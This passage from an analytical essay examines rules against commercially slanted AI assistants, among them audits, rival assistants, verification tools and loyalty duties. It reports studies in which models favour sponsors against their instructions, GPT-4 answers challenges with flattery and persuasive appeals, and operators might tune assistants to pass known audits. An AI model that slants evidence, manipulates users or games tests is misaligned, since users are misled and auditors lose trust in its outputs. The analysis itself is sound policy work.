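Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent disclosures, modelled on the political advertising regulation, to the identity labels that Article 50 requires. The notice would then include the chatbot's purpose and instructions. They recognise that the notice depends on what the operator reports and could mislead, so they argue that the disclosures should be binding and auditable.

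Disclosure laws do not set out how an audit would work. The simplest audit would compare the disclosure notice with the assistant's system prompt and the operator's contracts with sponsors. The auditor would need to see the live prompt without advance warning, so that the operator could not change it first. Operators may object that their prompts are trade secrets, but an auditor could inspect a prompt in confidence while the public saw only a summary.

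An auditor would need to read the prompt and also compare the assistant's answers with and without the commission, because some models in Wu and colleagues' tests favoured sponsors against their instructions.

Independent audits of chatbots are becoming a legal requirement for other purposes. Levy reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to an independent audit of their compliance. An audit of intent disclosures could work similarly, but the auditor would have to check whether the operator had described its aims honestly as well as whether the chatbot was safe.

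## Measures that supply the missing evidence

The shopper who perfectly discounted the dishwasher assistant's four favourable facts still ended up at 69%, because she needed the other six to reach 20%. A shopper who sees all ten facts reaches 20% even if she naively takes them at face value. Measures that supply the missing evidence can therefore protect people who ignore warnings or don't know what to do with them. The difficulty is finding someone who has the missing facts and a reason to show them.

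### Rival assistants

A competitor with opposing interests may supply the missing evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extended their example of a prosecutor and a judge by adding a defence attorney who wants every defendant acquitted. The prosecutor alone gets 60% of defendants convicted. The attorney alone would gather no evidence, because the judge acquits by default. When both can investigate, the judge learns the truth about every defendant in the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour).

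The same reasoning applies to two shopping assistants. Suppose again that a dishwasher suits 30 of every 100 shoppers, and that a shopper buys it if she is at least 50% sure it suits her. The retailer's assistant tries to persuade her to buy it, while a rival shop's assistant tries to dissuade her. Each can run any check but must report the result truthfully.

1. If a shopper's belief is above zero but below 50%, she won't buy. The retailer gains from a further check that lifts some of these shoppers to 50%.
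2. If her belief is at least 50% but below 100%, she will buy. The rival gains from a further check, such as a question about the hardness of her water, that puts some of these shoppers off.
3. Only when every shopper is certain does neither assistant have a reason to add anything.

All 100 shoppers then decide correctly, compared with 70 when the retailer's assistant is the only one. The result depends on a sender being able to add to what a rival has revealed but not remove any of it.

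A second assistant may add no evidence if it has the same interest as the first. If it belongs to the manufacturer, which also profits from every sale, neither assistant has a reason to ask about the water, and 60% of shoppers buy as before. Full revelation is technically also an equilibrium, because once one assistant has revealed everything, the other cannot undo it. But both would prefer to reveal less, and Gentzkow and Kamenica call the prediction of full revelation in such cases seemingly unappealing.

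Most competitors have partly opposed interests. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two firms advertise the quality of their products. When the second firm's product is good and the first firm's is bad, the consumer always finds out, but she may not find out whether both are good or both are bad. Dishwasher makers would similarly expose each other's weaknesses but keep quiet about a faulty pump they all buy from the same supplier.

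Each firm in that example can also reveal facts about its rival's product. But *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that when senders can disclose only the quality of their own products, each reveals more as the number of rivals grows and approaches full disclosure only as that number approaches infinity.

Adding a second sender can even leave the user worse off if disclosing evidence harms the sender, perhaps by giving away a trade secret. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies this problem for senders that hold separate pieces of evidence and can hide them but not fake them. A sender whose evidence is only moderately good stays silent, and the user underrates its case. A second sender's evidence will on average move her closer to the truth, so the first has even less reason to disclose. She can lose more from the first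 sender's silence than she gains from the second sender's evidence, even if the two have opposed interests.

The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. A sender that conceals bad news profits from the user's overestimate, and it expects a second sender's evidence to shrink that overestimate. Each sender therefore discloses more when the other is present. As an example of a concealment cost, Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. In this model, competition and penalties for concealment reinforce each other.

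Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019) tested how a rival sender affects disclosure in an experiment with 173 people. Each sender privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. Senders earned more if the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more if they guessed accurately. Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two and chose the one they preferred. The chosen sender then had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

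| Sender's number | Revealed it without a rival | Revealed it with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Receivers earned more under competition because they had to interpret silence less often, not because they got better at interpreting it. The argument for warnings assumes that the user applies the right discount and that the discount makes up for what the sender withheld. Competition can replace both assumptions with the requirement that the user hear from both sides. Sheth's receivers saw the two senders side by side, but a shopper who asks only the retailer's assistant gets no benefit from a rival elsewhere. The senders were also people, and nobody in these studies consulted two rival AI assistants.

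### Competition among AI providers with different biases

AI providers seldom have exactly opposite aims, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker condition can be enough. In its example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's goals include the patient's recovery, but it also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's goal.

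In general, the condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff:

u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

Here u is the user's payoff if she takes action a when the state of the world is y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the payoffs of the k AIs. The weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. If the two sides never differ by more than ε, then in any equilibrium the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

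The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doctor did worse than this. Any one of the AIs could switch to advising her as a perfectly aligned AI would, and she would follow its advice. In equilibrium no AI gains from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise. But that average stays within ε of her payoff (apart from the constant), and her payoff would rise by more than 2ε, so the average would have to rise.

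The argument assumes that it makes no difference which AI switches. This is true if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the doctor to the best available decision. It is also true, whether or not a perfectly aligned AI could do this, if she compares all the AIs beforehand and then uses only the best one. Relying on a single assistant can therefore be safe, but only if she has first compared it with the others and could have chosen one of them instead.

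The guarantee weakens when all the AIs gain from the same choice. Suppose each of two drug companies earns b when the doctor prescribes its drug, and she could also prescribe nothing. With equal weights, the AIs' average payoff is the patient's benefit plus b/2 for any prescription. The best constant leaves a gap of b/4, so the theorem allows her to do up to b/2 worse than with honest advice. The obvious risk is needless prescriptions, because neither AI's sponsor profits when she prescribes nothing.

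Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by giving a language model 100 variants of a prompt and treating each variant as a separate AI. They compared the variants' scores with another prompt's judgements of 1,000 ethical scenarios and with people's average ratings of films. The best weighted average had 52% less error than the best single variant on ethics and 71% less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single variant on films, so a user cannot count on the same benefit from averaging the answers herself. The benefit may also be smaller with commercial assistants, because they may all favour a purchase, whereas variants of a prompt err in many directions.

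In simulated markets with up to six AIs, the user's payoff rose as more AIs entered, and in most cases adding a second one was enough for a clear gain. The simulated user knew how each AI behaved and drew the right conclusions from what it told her, but real users often do neither. The theory therefore replaces the assumption about withheld facts but keeps the demanding assumptions about how people reason.

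A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends the result to many users with different goals. It finds that providers competing in a personalised market must reveal full information to win each user. This is more hopeful than the earlier case of a lone retailer, which could exploit personalisation by giving weaker recommendations to less demanding shoppers.

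### Checking the answer

A shopper with only one assistant could still check what it tells her. Liao and Sundar tested tools for doing so in *Chat but Verify*, and McVerry (2026) reports the results in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants each asked one question of what they believed was a new health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, a third group had to click it, and the rest had no such help.

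Nearly half of the people who could click the icon did so, and trust in the assistant fell only among those who did. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, which is a reason to include a group required to check. Participants also found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

These tools catch false claims, so they would miss strategic selection, which uses true ones. All four facts about the dishwasher would pass the check, and seeing four confirmations might even make the shopper more confident. A tool against selection would have to search for what the answer left out, using sources the retailer doesn't control. It would give the shopper the missing facts instead of leaving them to discount the answer, but they would still have to notice the tool and use it. The experiment did not test this kind of tool, but if usage were similar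 to what it found, an optional button would do nothing for about half of the people who saw it.

Questioning the assistant directly is a poor substitute. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) mentions 244 consultants, so the 72 may be a subgroup. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when consultants tried to check the model's suggestions.

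GPT-4 typically defended its first answer, starting with added statistics and analysis. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort, but kept its conclusion. Under continued questioning, it mixed appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Nobody had set it to favour a particular brand, so a model can argue persistently for a conclusion, as a salesperson would, even without a sponsor. However, defending an answer is a fault only when the answer is wrong, and the logs are better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how much harm it did. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

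MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data they had not asked for. Gentzkow and Kamenica's analysis of rival senders leaves out this problem, because it assumes that the user can take in everything without effort. In practice, if the retailer's assistant can answer one damaging fact from a rival assistant with forty favourable ones, the rival's fact may have little effect on the reader.

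Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and running separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another AI's output. A judge agent is in effect a rival assistant acting on the user's behalf. It could fail if it overlooked the same things as the first model, or if the retailer supplied it.

### A duty to show the other side

Lawmakers could instead require the assistant itself to present the evidence against its recommendation. This would be a kind of rule disclosure, and how much it helped would depend on what the duty covered.

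The table gives a naive shopper's beliefs about two dishwashers, with the same prior and likelihood ratios as before.

| What the assistant shows | Four facts in favour, six against | Eight facts in favour, two against |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable facts | 94% | 94% |
| Four favourable facts and one adverse fact | 89% | 89% |
| Equal numbers from each side | 50% | 50% |
| All ten facts | 20% | 98% |

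Only the full list lets her tell the machines apart. Showing her equal numbers from each side stops her from overrating the poor machine, but makes her underrate the good one just as badly. Giving equal time to both sides of a question is the same mistake when the evidence favors one side.

A duty to show the strongest adverse fact works better when one fact outweighs the rest. If one of the six concerned a fire risk and was 50 times as likely for a poor machine as for a sound one, adding it to the four favourable facts would cut her belief that the machine is sound from 94% to 24%. The retailer should not decide which fact is strongest, so the law would need a standard list of facts for each type of product, such as safety recalls and breakdown rates.

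An assistant that has read hundreds of reviews can't show them all, but it can report how many are unfavourable. A line such as "Of 300 reviews, 180 are unfavourable" conveys most of what the full list would, provided the reviews are independent and about equally informative. A count also stops a seller from quietly dropping unfavourable reviews, as in Gao's model.

For recommendations, the equivalent is a list of every option the assistant considered, with each option's price and other main features. Such a list might also change the recommendation, since the open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested almost stopped recommending the sponsored flight when the customer first asked for a comparison table. A legal duty to show the list might not work as well as a customer's request, because an operator could set its assistant to show the table and then argue against it.

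A duty to include adverse facts removes the need to assume that readers can make up for missing facts by discounting what they are told, but the sender can still adapt in other ways. The duty would have changed little for the models that Giannouris and colleagues tested, which slanted their summaries mainly through order and wording. A fixed format, with the adverse facts in a set place and in standard words, would leave less room for this. The duty also would not cover repair records that the retailer withheld from the assistant.

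Some users will misread even complete evidence. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, over a third of the investors who received no advice misread the two funds' fees. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a chatbot that had to show both funds' final values before recommending one.

### Independent audits

In an audit, a specialist checks for slant so that the user doesn't have to. The audit could follow the benchmark by Giannouris and colleagues. An auditor would give the assistant the same facts and customer question twice, once with the operator's real instructions and once with neutral ones, and attribute any consistent difference between the answers to the instructions.

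Neutral instructions should be chosen carefully. Giannouris and colleagues left the institutional role out of theirs because a title such as "enrolment specialist" already suggests a goal. Their other prompt left a model free to recommend the product openly while still presenting the facts evenly. An audit could likewise allow an assistant to recommend the retailer's dishwasher but not to obscure the breakdowns.

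An auditor can also detect a slant that no customer would notice. Suppose a commission raises the share of answers that recommend a sponsored flight from 50% to 60%. Roughly 400 trials with the commission and 400 without would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and running that many trials on an AI costs little.

Paired prompts have blind spots, however:

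- A slant that comes from training appears in both answers and cancels out. To detect flattery, the auditor would have to keep the instructions fixed and vary the opinion that the customer expresses.
- Supplying the facts skips the search for them, which is where an assistant with access to hundreds of reviews does most of its selecting. The auditor would also need to test the assistant with its real sources.
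- An operator could tune its assistant to a known test. Giannouris and colleagues have published their scenarios, so an official audit would need new ones that operators had not seen, sent through ordinary customer accounts.

Audits mainly remove the need to assume that the sender does not adapt, because repeated tests can reveal when it does. They don't give the shopper any missing facts unless the results have consequences, such as a fine or a published score. The benchmark shows that researchers can measure a slant under controlled conditions, but not whether regular audits would make operators reduce it.

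### Removing the conflict of interest

The measures described so far leave the assistant with a reason to slant the evidence. If it aimed to serve the user, it would still have to leave facts out, but it would have no reason to leave out the ones she most needs. She would also have no bias to discount, so she would not lose the benefit of good advice by distrusting it.

A duty of loyalty would require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would suit a general assistant or a travel adviser better than a shop, since few people expect a retailer to send them to a cheaper competitor. A retailer could perhaps owe a narrower duty to recommend the most suitable machine it sells, or to tell the user if none is suitable.

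Good instructions alone would not fulfil such a duty, because some of the models Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsors against their instructions. Regulators would therefore again need to audit the assistant's answers to judge its loyalty.

A ban on payment for recommendations removes the motive more directly. Britain has banned commissions on most new investment advice since the end of 2012, so clients now pay their advisers in other ways. The main objection is that if commissions fund a free assistant, a ban could leave people to choose between a subscription and no assistant. A ban on outside payments also would not remove the motive for a retailer that earns more from one of its own dishwashers than from another.

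As a compromise, the operator could keep its advertising income but separate advertising from answers. It would sell space next to the answer without giving the model any information about who had bought it, much as newspapers keep their advertising staff away from their reporters. The model then couldn't favour an airline for paying. The operator would also have to maintain this separation when improving the assistant, because choosing between prompts by how much revenue they bring in would gradually make the answers favour advertisers again.

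The book-shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro gives some idea of how much separation could achieve. Removing the sales pitch from the chatbot's answers had about six times the estimated effect of adding a warning and labels. But the researchers told the chatbot to be neutral, and did not test whether a company that depended on sponsors for its income would keep it neutral.

None of these rules would have helped Eugene Torres, whose chatbot had no sponsor and nothing to sell him. When the slant comes from training rather than payment, developers have to change the training or give users a source of evidence that does not depend on what they have already said.
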